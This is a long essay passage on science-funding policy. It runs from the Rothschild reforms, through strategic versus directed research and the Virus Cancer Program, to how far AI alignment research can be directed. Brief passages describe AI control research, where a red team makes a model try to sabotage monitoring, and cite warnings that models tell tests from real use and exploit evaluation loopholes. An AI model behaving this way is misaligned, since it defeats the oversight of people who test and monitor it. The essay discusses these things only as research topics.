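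Critics also complained that Rothschild relied on a linear model of science, in which basic research makes discoveries and applied research turns them into useful things. Under that model, a government could hand applied research to a customer without harming the rest. The Royal Society replied that research was a seamless web. Applied work raises basic questions, and nobody can tell beforehand which discovery will be useful. Dixon asked whether Whitehall could put the secret of cancer out to tender. Dainton's group wanted a third class, strategic research, for the general knowledge that practical work draws on.

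Rothschild could answer most of this criticism. He knew that applied research raised basic questions, and he was classifying projects by the reasons for paying for them, not describing how discoveries happen. A department can have a practical reason to fund work whose outcome nobody can foresee. But to defend his principle this way, he would have to give up the "pre-determined objectives". If the useful discovery may come from an unexpected direction, the customer can say in advance why it is funding the work but not what it will get.

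The scientists had a linear model of their own, in which applied science grows out of basic research. In February 1972 The Spectator reported that a new study by Frederic Jevons and colleagues at Manchester University had exposed myths in that model too.

The most awkward objection for Rothschild was that he had not shown that anything was wrong. He gave no example of a research council failing a department, and he did not explain how he arrived at his percentages. When an MP asked Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, whether the Medical Research Council had ever refused a project that the health department suggested, she answered "Never". Kennet added that the councils already came under a minister, Thatcher, who answered to Parliament. The councils therefore had some accountability before the reform.

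Rothschild's supporters thought there was too little oversight of the research councils. The Earl of Bessborough, who opened the debate, complained that Parliament learned about the councils' programmes only after the councils had carried them out. Lord Byers found it odd that so much applied work had no customer to commission or approve it. He answered the charge that departments could not define objectives by saying that the sooner they learned, the better.

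One exchange suggests how much they had to learn. Rothschild had told MPs that the government spent very little on research into ageing, compared with hundreds of thousands of pounds on molecular biology. Kennet said the figure covered only projects with "ageing" in the title and missed all the work on diseases of old age. Another peer asked whether molecular biology might itself be relevant to ageing. A customer can't say what is missing from a field without knowing what researchers are already doing, and project titles are a poor guide to that.

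Rothschild told MPs that "user" and "commission" would do as well as "customer" and "contractor", and he dropped his demand that councils refuse a contract only if the department agreed with their reasons. In July 1972 the government published a White Paper, its formal statement of policy, which adopted nearly all his other proposals. The government cut the proposed agricultural transfer to £10 million, or 53 per cent of that council's budget, but took £5.5 million from the Medical Research Council, almost as much as Rothschild had wanted. Departments were to define their requirements, and contractors were to advise on whether they could meet them.

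### Agriculture

For the first ten years the reform did not change agricultural research much. The ministry's first Chief Scientist, Charles Pereira, had directed one of the Agricultural Research Council's stations, and he settled broad programmes of basic and applied work in discussions with the directors of the council's institutes. Speakers in a Lords debate said it was commonly thought that the new system worked best in agriculture, and guessed that this was because the council had only one customer (Hansard, 1977). The Natural Environment Research Council had about six, and Kennet had heard of a ten-person university unit with five government customers.

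The ministry's record as a judge of farmers' needs looked worse in the late 1980s. Thatcher's government decided that industry should pay for research that was close to the market, so departments withdrew some 30 per cent of the funding. Industry took over only a limited amount of what the ministry dropped. Parker, who joined the Chief Scientist's group at the ministry in 1988, concluded that the ministry had not been very effective at choosing research and had not noticed that nobody was using the results. Parker observed that much of the abandoned research was of little interest to industry at all, although companies may also decline to pay for useful work if the benefit is spread over thousands of farms. A good part of the abandoned research grew out of projects that the council had chosen before 1971, so the episode reflects badly on the scientists as well as the ministry.

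In the same years, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury tightened their guidance on managing contractors. The ministry replaced its large programmes, each usually awarded to a single institute, with much smaller projects with narrow, fixed objectives. Institute directors lost control over their own work, and some researchers lost so many pieces of work that their posts became hard to sustain.

The change took up more of the ministry's staff time. Someone has to write each fixed objective, negotiate it and check the result, so a ministry that divides one programme into 30 projects has to do this 30 times. Parker recalls that the number of scientists on the ministry's staff roughly tripled and that it needed more administrators as well. The scientists had large budgets to spend and put most of their effort into placing contracts, proportionally less into following the work, and less still into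 asking what the results meant for policy. In his words, they became "commissioning machines", with little time left to advise anyone. The Department of the Environment, which kept most of its scientists inside its policy teams, had less of this problem.

Parker's account is a memoir by someone who later helped to undo the system, and the tripling is his own observation, not a published count. It is also unfair to blame everything on Rothschild, because the ministry had followed the customer-contractor principle since the early 1970s without breaking up its programmes. It broke them up only when central government pressed for tighter contracts. In the late 1980s the ministry applied the stronger claim about specific, pre-determined objectives. Parker's evidence counts against that claim much more than against the idea of a department as customer.

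The reversal came after the epidemic of BSE (mad cow disease) and the public inquiry into how the government had handled it. The ministry's successor, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, moved responsibility for science into its policy teams and treated commissioning as a way to support advice.

### Health

The health department had more experience as a customer than most departments. Since 1967 it had required a named internal customer for every project in its research on health and social services, and by 1972–73 the programme's budget was £13.3 million. It handled the money from the Medical Research Council very differently.

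Under a 1973 agreement, the department could give the council either a specific commission, which set out the department's research requirements in detail, or a broad commission, which named a general area and let the council decide what research to do in it. The agreement made broad commissions the norm and the council "the final authority for scientific policy". The department kept a technical right to refuse payment for work the council had approved, but said it had no intention of using it. It also promised the council a reasonably steady flow of money.

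When the government's auditor examined the results in 1977, the council had accepted £10.4 million of commissions, and 97 per cent of that came from the health departments. Only two of the health departments' commissions, together worth £110,000, were specific. In September 1979 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the department had mostly handed over to the council "the customer's normal responsibility for defining the objectives". It recommended that the government consider abandoning formal commissioning in the field if it added nothing of substance. Ministers agreed that November. In April 1981 £13.9 million a year went back to the science budget for the council, which raised the council's own budget by about a fifth.

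In March 1979, six months before the committee reported, the government published a much more favourable review of its own reforms in a White Paper. It concluded that the reforms "appear to have strengthened the government's R&D machinery" and that departments were increasingly able to act as "enlightened customers". It proposed no special treatment for medical research. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the government was praising the machinery (the scientific staff, the committees and the contacts between departments and councils), while the committee was asking who decided what the money was for.

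### Why the health department gave up

The usual explanation is that the department was never competent to commission biomedical research, and never could be. The Medical Research Council's secretary, James Gowans, persuaded the Public Accounts Committee of this. Arthur Buller, the department's Chief Scientist from 1978, said the same. His predecessor, Douglas Black, recalled that nobody in the department, himself included, could think of enough specific commissions to use up anywhere near the £5 million transferred from the council.

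Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel gave a subtler version in the first edition of *Government and Research* (1983). They had studied the department for seven years, reading its papers and sitting in on private meetings where officials and scientists planned and judged research. They argued that the department lacked authority as much as skill. The council could rely on an established scientific community that claimed the right to judge its own work. The department based its claim to authority on administrative need and social usefulness as well as scientific merit, and that claim was less well established. Its officials failed to put forward ideas for new biomedical research, and the panel it set up to oversee the commissions closed in 1977 without finding a useful role.

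Davies, who worked from the archives, thinks the department never seriously tried. He found that doctors who moved easily between the department and the council had negotiated the 1973 agreement among themselves and told the department's administrators only afterwards. Black, who helped to negotiate for the department as its incoming Chief Scientist, had publicly opposed Rothschild's proposals and still chaired one of the council's boards at the time. He later wrote in his private papers that his contribution had been to show that the arrangement "didn't work". Buller described himself as "a believer in the MRC". Davies thinks that the medical profession united to protect the council, and that the oversight panel failed because the agreement had left it almost nothing to do.

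The department had also known of research it could ask for. In 1971 Richard Cohen, who ran much of its research, told Rothschild's staff that the council was neglecting immunisation, nutrition, environmental toxicology, kidney dialysis and epidemiology. He wanted half the council's spending on public health, clinical medicine and social medicine to move to the health departments. Two years later the department signed an agreement that covered only "biomedical research", a term the council had adopted during the controversy to argue that its work was indivisible.

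Davies has the better evidence on why the department placed so few specific commissions. Kogan and Henkel watched the department more closely than anyone, but in the final years of their study they were following its review of the research units it funded, and they did not explain how ministers came to return the money. Still, Davies has not shown that a determined department would have succeeded. Cohen's list named neglected fields but did not set objectives for spending £5 million a year. Other departments, such as the Home Office, placed more than 40 specific commissions with the council. But all the commissions from outside health came to about 3 per cent of £10.4 million, so these cannot have averaged more than £10,000 each. Departments could evidently specify small medical studies, but nobody has shown that they could have specified a national programme.

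The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the department lacked competence, it needed better scientists. But if Davies is right, it had eminent scientists who did not want it to be the customer, and recruiting more scientists from the same circle would not have helped. A government that hires AI safety experts from the organisations it funds could have the same problem.

### Accountability for purpose

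Rothschild treated as one job two that a government can separate. The first is being accountable for the purpose of the research, which means saying what public benefit the money is for, why this field deserves it, and whether the work still relates to that benefit. The second is writing the research question. His argument about national needs supports giving the first job to a department, but it gives no reason to think that a department will be good at the second.

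Kogan and Henkel similarly found that where the facts are scattered and people disagree about values, officials and researchers have to identify the problem together, and officials have to work hard to specify useful research and absorb the results. Kogan and colleagues allow that the customer-contractor relationship may be more likely to succeed where the product is easier to specify. They also describe how much the department's position varied by field. In nursing research it had almost no rival funders and an obvious interest, since the National Health Service employed nearly all nurses. In biomedical research it faced a council with its own money and committees and a much higher scientific reputation.

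Accountability for purpose outlasted the rest of the reform. Even Parker, who blames Rothschild for a lot, credits him with introducing it to publicly funded research. The government abandoned the customer-contractor principle in biomedical research in 1981, but reaffirmed the principle in 1993.

A broad commission can still be accountable if the customer can refuse to pay for work that serves no need it recognises. In the health case, the department lost control because it promised not to refuse. It could have kept the right to refuse and still let the council write the questions within a broad area. AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants also left the questions to researchers, but AISI kept the final choice of what to fund.

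## Strategic and directed research in a field without settled methods

Science-policy writers call research strategic when the funder, such as a health department, sets the field and the purpose but lets researchers choose the questions. In directed research, the funder also sets the problem and the result it expects. In basic research, the funder sets none of these and supports researchers in fields they choose themselves.

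Suppose a mathematician studies why neural networks work well on examples they were not trained on. On a basic grant, she does this because nobody fully understands it. On a strategic grant, she does it because the funder wants AI systems whose behaviour people can predict, and she may switch to a better question in the same field. On a directed grant, she must deliver a specific result, perhaps a proof that a certain kind of network fails no more than once in a million uses. Her first month's work could be identical under all three. These categories describe the terms between a funder and a researcher, so nobody can reliably sort finished papers into them.

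### Where the classes came from

Rothschild divided research into only two classes, basic and applied. Dainton's group, in its own 1971 report, used three. Tactical science was the work that departments and companies needed for their immediate business. Strategic science was the broader work that tactical science depends on, and it also had practical aims. Basic science was done without a specific application in view, and kept up the country's stock of knowledge and trained scientists.

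Dainton accepted some use of contracts, but he wanted departments to influence the research councils mainly by having officials sit on the councils' committees, as the Earl of Bessborough explained in a 1972 debate recorded in Hansard. An official on a committee can argue about a research question while scientists are still choosing it, and doesn't have to write the question beforehand.

In *The Rothschild and Dainton Reports*, the Nutrition Society objected that the three kinds of work intertwine and can be separated only in extreme cases. That is fair as a description of laboratories, but it matters less if the classification describes who decides what.

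Later definitions of strategic research mostly kept Dainton's idea. In 1984, the British science policy researchers John Irvine and Ben Martin defined strategic research as basic research that people do because they expect its combined findings to help solve current or future practical problems they can already identify. Rip's *Towards Post-Modern Universities* quotes this definition and connects it with a new regime in which governments expect science to be useful without saying exactly how.

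The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which statisticians use to count research spending, calls the same idea "oriented basic research". Its example is research on energy saving that has a general direction but no specific use in mind. Applied research, by contrast, aims at a specific practical objective, and the manual allows for "specific and predetermined objectives", which is close to Rothschild's phrase. But the manual counts work as research only if the outcome is uncertain, including whether researchers can meet the objectives. A funder can therefore set an objective in advance but can't assume that the research will achieve it.

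In a January 1987 report on civil research and development, a House of Lords committee defined strategic research as work "undertaken with eventual practical applications in mind even though these cannot be clearly specified". According to The Scientist's *Britain Seeks Strategic Research Funds*, the committee wanted to fund it separately from both the ordinary support for academic science and the customer-contractor relationship. The peers evidently thought that a customer would ask for too much detail, and that academic funders might not insist on enough practical relevance.

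| Class | What the funder fixes | What researchers choose | Dainton's term | Nearest OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Who gets the money | Field, questions and methods | Basic | Pure basic |
| Strategic | Field and reason | Questions and methods | Strategic | Oriented basic |
| Directed | Problem and expected result | Often the methods | Tactical | Applied |

The bottom row is the loosest match, because research can have a practical aim that the researcher chose alone. *Strategic research for industrial applications* (2019), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes tactical research as applying "established scientific knowledge and methods" to practical problems. That condition matters for AI safety, because if a field has no established methods, a funder cannot buy tactical research in this sense, however precisely it writes the contract.

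In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the American political scientist Donald Stokes gave the best-known alternative to placing research on a line from basic to applied. He classified research by whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and, separately, by whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the atom, Thomas Edison sought only use, and Louis Pasteur sought both. Most alignment research would fall into Pasteur's category. In slides that Ireland's Higher Education Authority (HEA) published in 2017, Arie Rip objects that the scheme celebrates heroes and leaves the fourth box, for research with neither aim, empty, although much ordinary science with useful results belongs there. He would treat strategic research as the normal case, with Bohr and Edison as the extremes.

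Stokes's scheme also leaves out who chose the problem. In 1865 the French government asked Pasteur to find out what was killing the country's silkworms, which he had never worked on. The government chose the problem but did not dictate what he would find.

Companies sometimes fund research in the same way. *Selecting industrial research projects* advises firms to choose scientific fields relevant to their objectives and let researchers pick projects on scientific merit, since nobody can predict what each project will achieve. So academics are not the only people who favor strategic funding.

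### Canada's two streams

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has separate streams for investigator-led and government-directed research. Experts propose the questions in the "applied and investigator-led" stream, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs that stream with C$27 million from the government, a little over half of the institute's budget. Brooks (2024) reported in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* that the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, runs a "government-directed" programme.

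CIFAR's stream is strategic rather than basic research. Researchers choose their own questions within areas the programme sets. The programme used the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, to choose its first topics, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. CIFAR said a later group of eight projects all concerned AI's effects on society, with topics such as Indigenous data sovereignty and the certification of AI for professional roles.

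The grants are mostly small. In 2025 the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (CIFAR, 2026). Ten of these were apparently the one-year "Catalyst Grants" of C$100,000 each described in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), which would leave about C$1.4 million for the other two. In February 2026 CIFAR also put C$1 million into the British-led Alignment Project, where four Canadian projects can receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). One-year grants suit questions that may look misguided a year later, but they give research groups little reason to start longer projects.

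"Government-directed" is a looser term than "directed research". It means that the government chooses the projects, but the government may leave the results open, as the French government did with Pasteur.

### What "strategic" means in the UKRI budget

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees Britain's research councils. Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Bill Debate* (2017) records that a peer tried to write "basic, applied and strategic" science into UKRI's functions during debate on the bill that created it. According to UKRI's *2026 budget allocations*, the body has divided most of its money since April 2026 into three "buckets" for curiosity-driven research, strategic government and societal priorities, and support for innovative companies. A fourth bucket funds what the others share, such as infrastructure and skills.

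UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* allocates £14.5 billion to curiosity-driven research over the four years to March 2030. £8.9 billion of that goes to English universities, mostly as block grants, and only £3.3 billion goes to projects that applicants propose. Strategic priorities get £8.3 billion, and this research must have "clear objectives, measurable impacts".

UKRI uses "strategic" to mean nearly the opposite of what the Lords committee meant. The committee applied the word to research whose applications nobody could clearly specify, while UKRI applies it to research that must have clear objectives. In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030*, UKRI's chief executive describes this part of the budget as applying research to make a tangible difference to people's lives. He presumably means that the priorities are strategic, but the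 research itself would often be what Dainton called tactical.

This change had a precedent. In *Science Policy*, a 1985 essay for British government advisers, Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) called research strategic when "clear technological objectives" guide the investment. They still expected a strategic programme to cover several projects and disciplines and to range from fundamental to applied work. A programme that broad needs a clear goal but hardly needs a fixed result for each project.

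Much of UKRI's new money for AI is in the strategic category, where AI spending rises from £143 million in 2026–27 to £397 million in 2029–30. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) contrasted this increase with broadly flat funding for curiosity-driven work. UKRI's tables do not separate AI safety from the rest of AI.

Alignment research fits awkwardly into either category. Calling it curiosity-driven understates its obvious public purpose, but its impact is hard to measure. UKRI also wants its targeted programmes to attract an average of £3 of private investment for each £1 of public money, a target poorly suited to research whose main benefit is preventing harm. UKRI can still fund such work, since the £3 is an average across the portfolio. It also says it will adjust its plans as it goes, and it already backs the Alignment Project.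 But a programme manager who reads "clear objectives" strictly would have to turn down a good deal of strategic research in the older sense.

### Polanyi and Weinberg on steering science

In 1962 Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the classic argument that outsiders cannot steer science at all. His essay "The Republic of Science" describes a group trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each person a share of the pieces to work on alone would fail, because few of the pieces in any share would fit together. The helpers do best if they work on the puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A manager who told each helper what to do would limit the group to the steps the manager alone could see.

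"You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," Polanyi wrote, "you cannot shape it." He thought that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but that each can judge the neighbouring parts, and that these overlapping judgements keep standards roughly equal across the whole. He thought practical benefits were even harder to foresee than discoveries, since they depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. He recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio for a possible use of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy, and neither could think of one, seven months before the United States dropped the atomic bomb.

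The radio story is an odd choice because, when Polanyi and Russell were stuck for an answer, the American government was running one of the largest directed research programmes in history to build the atomic bomb. They did not know because it was secret. Polanyi could correctly reply that the physics came first, from people who were not trying to make a weapon. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in 1938. His argument is much stronger against planning discoveries than against directing research that applies them.

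Polanyi's argument also relies on scientists being able to recognise a good result. In a field with shared standards, researchers working on related problems can see that a result is good and adjust their own work. In alignment, researchers quite often think that another group's promising result measures the wrong thing. Polanyi still gives a reason to distrust a ministry's judgement in such a field, but without shared standards, the scientific community he would trust instead is also less reliable.

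Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had to divide money between fields. His 1963 paper "Criteria for Scientific Choice" separates internal criteria from external ones. People inside a field can judge the internal criteria, which are whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are the field's technological merit, its social merit and its scientific merit, by which he meant how much it helps neighbouring sciences. Weinberg thought a field could not judge these for itself, because specialists rarely doubt that their subject matters.

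He applied the criteria to several fields, and his judgement of the behavioural sciences is close to what one might say about AI safety now. He rated the researchers and the importance of the subject highly, but he doubted that they saw clearly how to attack its main problems. He was content for their budget to stay small until most of them agreed on fruitful starting points.

Weinberg offered no formula for weighing readiness against importance. Metcalfe and Georghiou wanted to compare programmes by their economic return, partly because they thought there was no clear-cut measure of knowledge. This comparison would help with research into better batteries, but to use it for alignment, someone would have to price a disaster that may not happen and estimate how much one project reduces its likelihood.

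### The finalization thesis

In the 1970s, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, argued that a field's openness to outside goals depends on how mature its theory is. They called this idea "finalization", from the Latin for an end or purpose. A science is finalized when outside goals guide how people develop its theory, not just how they use it.

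They described three phases. In the exploratory phase, a field has no theory to organise it, and researchers collect, classify and experiment. In the second phase, the field has a central theory, and researchers work on the problems they must solve to develop it, whether or not anyone else cares about them. In the finalized phase, the theory is more or less complete, and researchers can extend it for particular purposes. In fluid mechanics, for example, the basic equations date from the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth the wish to build aircraft led to new theories of how air moves over a wing.

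Böhme and his colleagues expected outsiders to meet most resistance in the middle phase of a field's development, when researchers take their agenda from a successful theory, rather than in the immature phase. An immature field is open to outside goals because it has no strong agenda of its own, so a government can attract researchers to the problem it cares about. But the goal can't guide the growth of theory there, because there is no theory to extend. Researchers have to use trial and error, and when something works they often cannot say why, or whether it will work again under new conditions.

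Of the five levels of an objective, a funder in an immature field can fix the purpose and the problem, and it may get useful results. But it can't reliably work backwards from the result it wants to the steps that would produce it, and a plan for directed research usually has to include those steps.

German critics attacked the thesis as an invitation to political control of science. A more practical problem for funders is telling which phase a field is in. In the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum theory, some physicists thought their subject was nearly complete. Definitions of maturity also differ. Metcalfe and Georghiou call a field mature when it has used up most of its research agenda and each further advance costs much more, whereas the Starnberg group thought a field matured when its theory was complete and goal-led research could begin.

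### The Virus Cancer Program

During the 1972 Lords debate, Bessborough cited the American physicist and science policy expert Harvey Brooks, who thought Rothschild's proposals were mild by American standards and a step in a direction that had worked in the United States. American agencies did buy a lot of research by contract, but one of their most ambitious attempts to do so was already going badly.

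In 1964 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute $10 million to look for viruses that cause human leukaemia. The effort later took in other cancers and became the Virus Cancer Program. The search was reasonable because researchers had found viruses that caused leukaemia in chickens and mice, and vaccines had recently brought polio under control. If a virus caused human leukaemia, a vaccine might prevent it too.

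Two of the institute's officials, Carl Baker and Louis Carrese, planned the work with what they called the convergence technique. They worked backwards from the goal to the steps it required. Researchers would find a virus in human tumours, grow it, show that it caused cancer, and then develop a vaccine or another means of control. The planners set criteria for moving from each phase to the next. Managers then commissioned the work from universities and companies, mainly through contracts rather than the institute's usual grants.

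The cancer planners put their steps in a logical order, but every step after the first depended on a virus that nobody had found. In 1971 the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Engineers can plan backwards from a moon landing because they can use physics to calculate how much fuel a rocket needs, but the cancer planners had no comparable knowledge to work from.

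A committee led by Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, reviewed the programme and reported in 1974. It criticised the programme's management because some of the people who oversaw contracts also received programme money, and outside scientists had too little say in reviewing the work. These faults could have spoiled a programme in any field, but the committee also thought that scientists knew too little, both when the programme began and at the time of the review, to justify such a narrow target. It wanted the institute to open the programme to more researchers and more outside review.

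The programme never produced a vaccine against human leukaemia. Several supposed human cancer viruses turned out to be animal viruses that had contaminated the samples. The general premise was better than this record suggests, because viruses contribute to more than a tenth of human cancers worldwide. Vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent many of them. But the important discoveries about those two viruses came largely from outside the programme, which concentrated on a different family, the retroviruses.

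The programme's money and materials contributed to results it had not planned. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that retroviruses use to copy their genes into DNA. Programme officials had helped supply Baltimore with virus. In 1976 a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus, working partly on a programme contract, showed that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus came from a normal gene in healthy birds. This suggested looking for the cause of cancer in damage to a cell's own genes rather than in an invading virus. Robert Gallo's laboratory at the institute announced the first human retrovirus in 1980. It causes a rare leukaemia in adults, and the methods used to find it helped researchers identify HIV a few years later.

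The benefits were large and unplanned, which seems to support Polanyi, but only in part. Some of the discoveries depended on viruses and reagents that the institute had deliberately paid to have produced in bulk, and the institute had also drawn many researchers into the field. No one can say how much the same money would have achieved as ordinary grants, though it might have achieved more, given what the Zinder committee said about the reviewing.

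The finalization thesis fits the case better. The government succeeded in directing an immature field towards its problem, as Böhme and his colleagues would have expected, but failed when it tried to plan the steps to a result. It would have found the same weakness in 1964 if it had put Weinberg's question about readiness to someone other than the programme's own scientists.

### Whether alignment has agreed methods

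The organisations that fund alignment research do not claim that its methods are settled. The UK AI Security Institute says on its Alignment Project site that today's methods for training and controlling AI systems are likely to be insufficient for future ones. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the project, says that the goals may be simple to state but that making them concrete still requires a lot of research. In Rothschild's terms, the customer is asking the contractor to help specify what to order.

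The project's advisers also emphasise different approaches. Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, both computer scientists, favour methods that give provable guarantees. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist, looks to the study of human intelligence. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, hopes for work that will both reduce the risks and clarify how severe they are. AISI presumably chose advisers from several disciplines on purpose, so their differences are weak evidence on their own.

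A reversal in interpretability is better evidence. By 2024 many researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to name. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler classifier at recognising harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. Anthropic went on using related tools, and the next month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Two of the leading groups had drawn different conclusions about a central tool within weeks of each other. A government that had signed a three-year contract for sparse autoencoders in 2024 would still have been committed to them after one of those groups had shifted its priorities.

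The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio again led, raised doubts about methods that had looked more settled. He and his colleagues warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. They found that safeguards were improving but each still had significant weaknesses, which is a reason for developers to use several at once.

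A government can direct research towards a result in the more mature parts of AI safety, some of which have borrowed their methods from older fields. Researchers who run human uplift studies can assign participants at random, as doctors do in a drug trial. Researchers testing a safeguard can pay skilled attackers to try to break it and count how often the attackers succeed. They argue about sample sizes and how hard the attackers tried, but they mostly agree on what sort of study would answer the question.

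Control research, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, is somewhere in between. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed a procedure for it in 2023. One team designs monitoring and other defences, a second team makes the model attack them as cleverly as it can, and the researchers measure how much sabotage gets through and how much useful work the model still does. The test is reasonably clear, and a funder could write it into a contract. Its weakness is the assumption that the attacking team is at least as resourceful as a future model would be.

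Researchers have much less to agree on when it comes to the central aims of alignment. Training on human ratings works well enough in practice, but they lack a theory for predicting when the good behaviour will carry over to more capable systems. This closely resembles the exploratory phase in the finalization thesis, in which researchers get results by trial and error and cannot tell how far those results extend.

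By this standard, a government can direct researchers to work on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but it should be wary of ordering a finished method by 2029. It could also order supporting materials, as the cancer institute did. For AI safety, these could include computing time and sets of models with known faults, which are easy to specify and remain useful to researchers who otherwise disagree.

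### The argument from urgency

Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years may think there is too little time to let the field mature. On this view, a directed programme with a one-in-twenty chance of success is worth funding, because the harm it might prevent is enormous and open-ended research would probably finish too late.

The logic is sound when only results before a deadline count. A low chance of success is then no argument against directed research unless the alternative has a higher one. If open research has a 2 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, a directed programme with a 5 per cent chance is better at the same cost, even though it will probably fail.

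But direction has to raise the odds of success, and whether it does depends on what the funder specifies. Suppose that researchers have proposed n approaches to an urgent problem, that exactly one can work, and that nobody can tell which. Let c(B) be the chance of finishing the right approach in time with a budget of B. A funder that puts everything into one approach picks the right one with probability 1/n, so its chance of success is c(B)/n. If it splits the money equally, the right approach gets B/n, and the chance of success is c(B/n).

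If one of five approaches is right but nobody knows which, the full budget might give the right one a 25 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a fifth of the budget a 10 per cent chance. Funding a single approach then succeeds 5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for splitting the money equally among all five. Splitting is never worse as long as extra money brings diminishing returns. Metcalfe and Georghiou expected such returns when a programme spends more to reach the same understanding sooner, and attributed them to the existing state of knowledge, which money cannot quickly change.

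The opposite is true if an approach needs some minimum sum before it can work at all. A method that has to be tried on the largest models may achieve nothing with a fifth of the necessary computing power. A funder then has to gamble on fewer approaches or find a bigger budget. The American atomic bomb programme found a bigger budget and developed several ways of producing its nuclear material at the same time.

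Urgency is a good reason for a funder to specify the research problem, since money spent on other questions cannot help before the deadline. It is a much weaker reason to specify the method. It can also justify specifying a result, if the funder accepts that the programme will probably fail and pays for competent attempts even if they fail.

The company OpenAI tried something close to this in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team that would aim to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to do much of the work. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and abandoned the deadline. Less than a year had passed, which was too short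 to show whether four years would have been enough. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said that the team had been struggling to get computing power.

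## Measured comparisons of open and specified calls

Nobody can rerun the Virus Cancer Program with ordinary grants to see whether it would have achieved more, so economists have looked for funders that paid for similar work in two ways at the same time and compared the results. Three of their studies, one on military technology and two on biomedical science, are relevant to how much a funder should specify.

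### Two kinds of call at the US Air Force

American agencies with large research budgets must spend part of them on small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. A company first receives a small Phase 1 award to show that an idea could work, and may then apply for a larger Phase 2 award to build a prototype. The Air Force used to ask for specific products, such as an affordable conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added open calls, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the service might need. On the scale of five levels, a specified call fixed the result, while an open call fixed little more than the purpose.

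In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared open and specified calls by following 2,283 companies until January 2023. The companies had applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers could use the scores and names of losing companies, which the Air Force never publishes, because Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell took an unpaid Defense Department appointment to do the research.

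Howell and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies that narrowly won an award with companies that narrowly missed one. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because reviewers try to pick the better companies, and those might have done well anyway. A typical specified topic attracted about 14 proposals and had money for two or three. Government experts independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determined how far down the ranking the awards went. If there was money for three awards, the companies ranked third and fourth were probably about equally good. If companies just above the cutoff later do better than companies just below it, the award is the likely reason.

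In simplified form, the model is Y = bA + d(A × O) + controls. Y is 1 if the company later has an outcome such as a patent, A is 1 if it won an award, and O is 1 if the call was open. The effect of winning a specified award is b, and the effect of winning an open one is b + d. The controls include the company's score and its distance from the line, and companies near the line get more weight.

| Later outcome | Share of all companies | Effect of a specified award (percentage points) | Effect of an open award (percentage points) |
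|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

The gap between open and specified awards is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for each of the first four outcomes. Specified awards seem mainly to have helped companies win more SBIR awards, which Howell and colleagues call lock-in, though that estimate is only weakly significant. The Air Force does not want companies to depend on SBIR awards, because it can put a technology into use only through a later contract from another budget.

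The estimates are imprecise. For defence contracts, the gap is 20 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 39. Part of that gap arises because specified awards appeared to harm their winners, an effect that may be mostly noise. If specified awards had no effect, the gaps would be nearer 11 points for contracts and 9 for patents. In a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, the gaps were about 9 points for contracts and 11 for patents, and the estimates were more precise.

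### What else could explain the gap

The open awards were smaller and shorter, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months for the specified awards. That should have favoured the specified calls. Nearly 10 per cent of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent of applicants to specified calls. The near-miss comparison accounts for differences between winners and losers within each kind of call, but an award might still do more for the sort of company that open calls attract.

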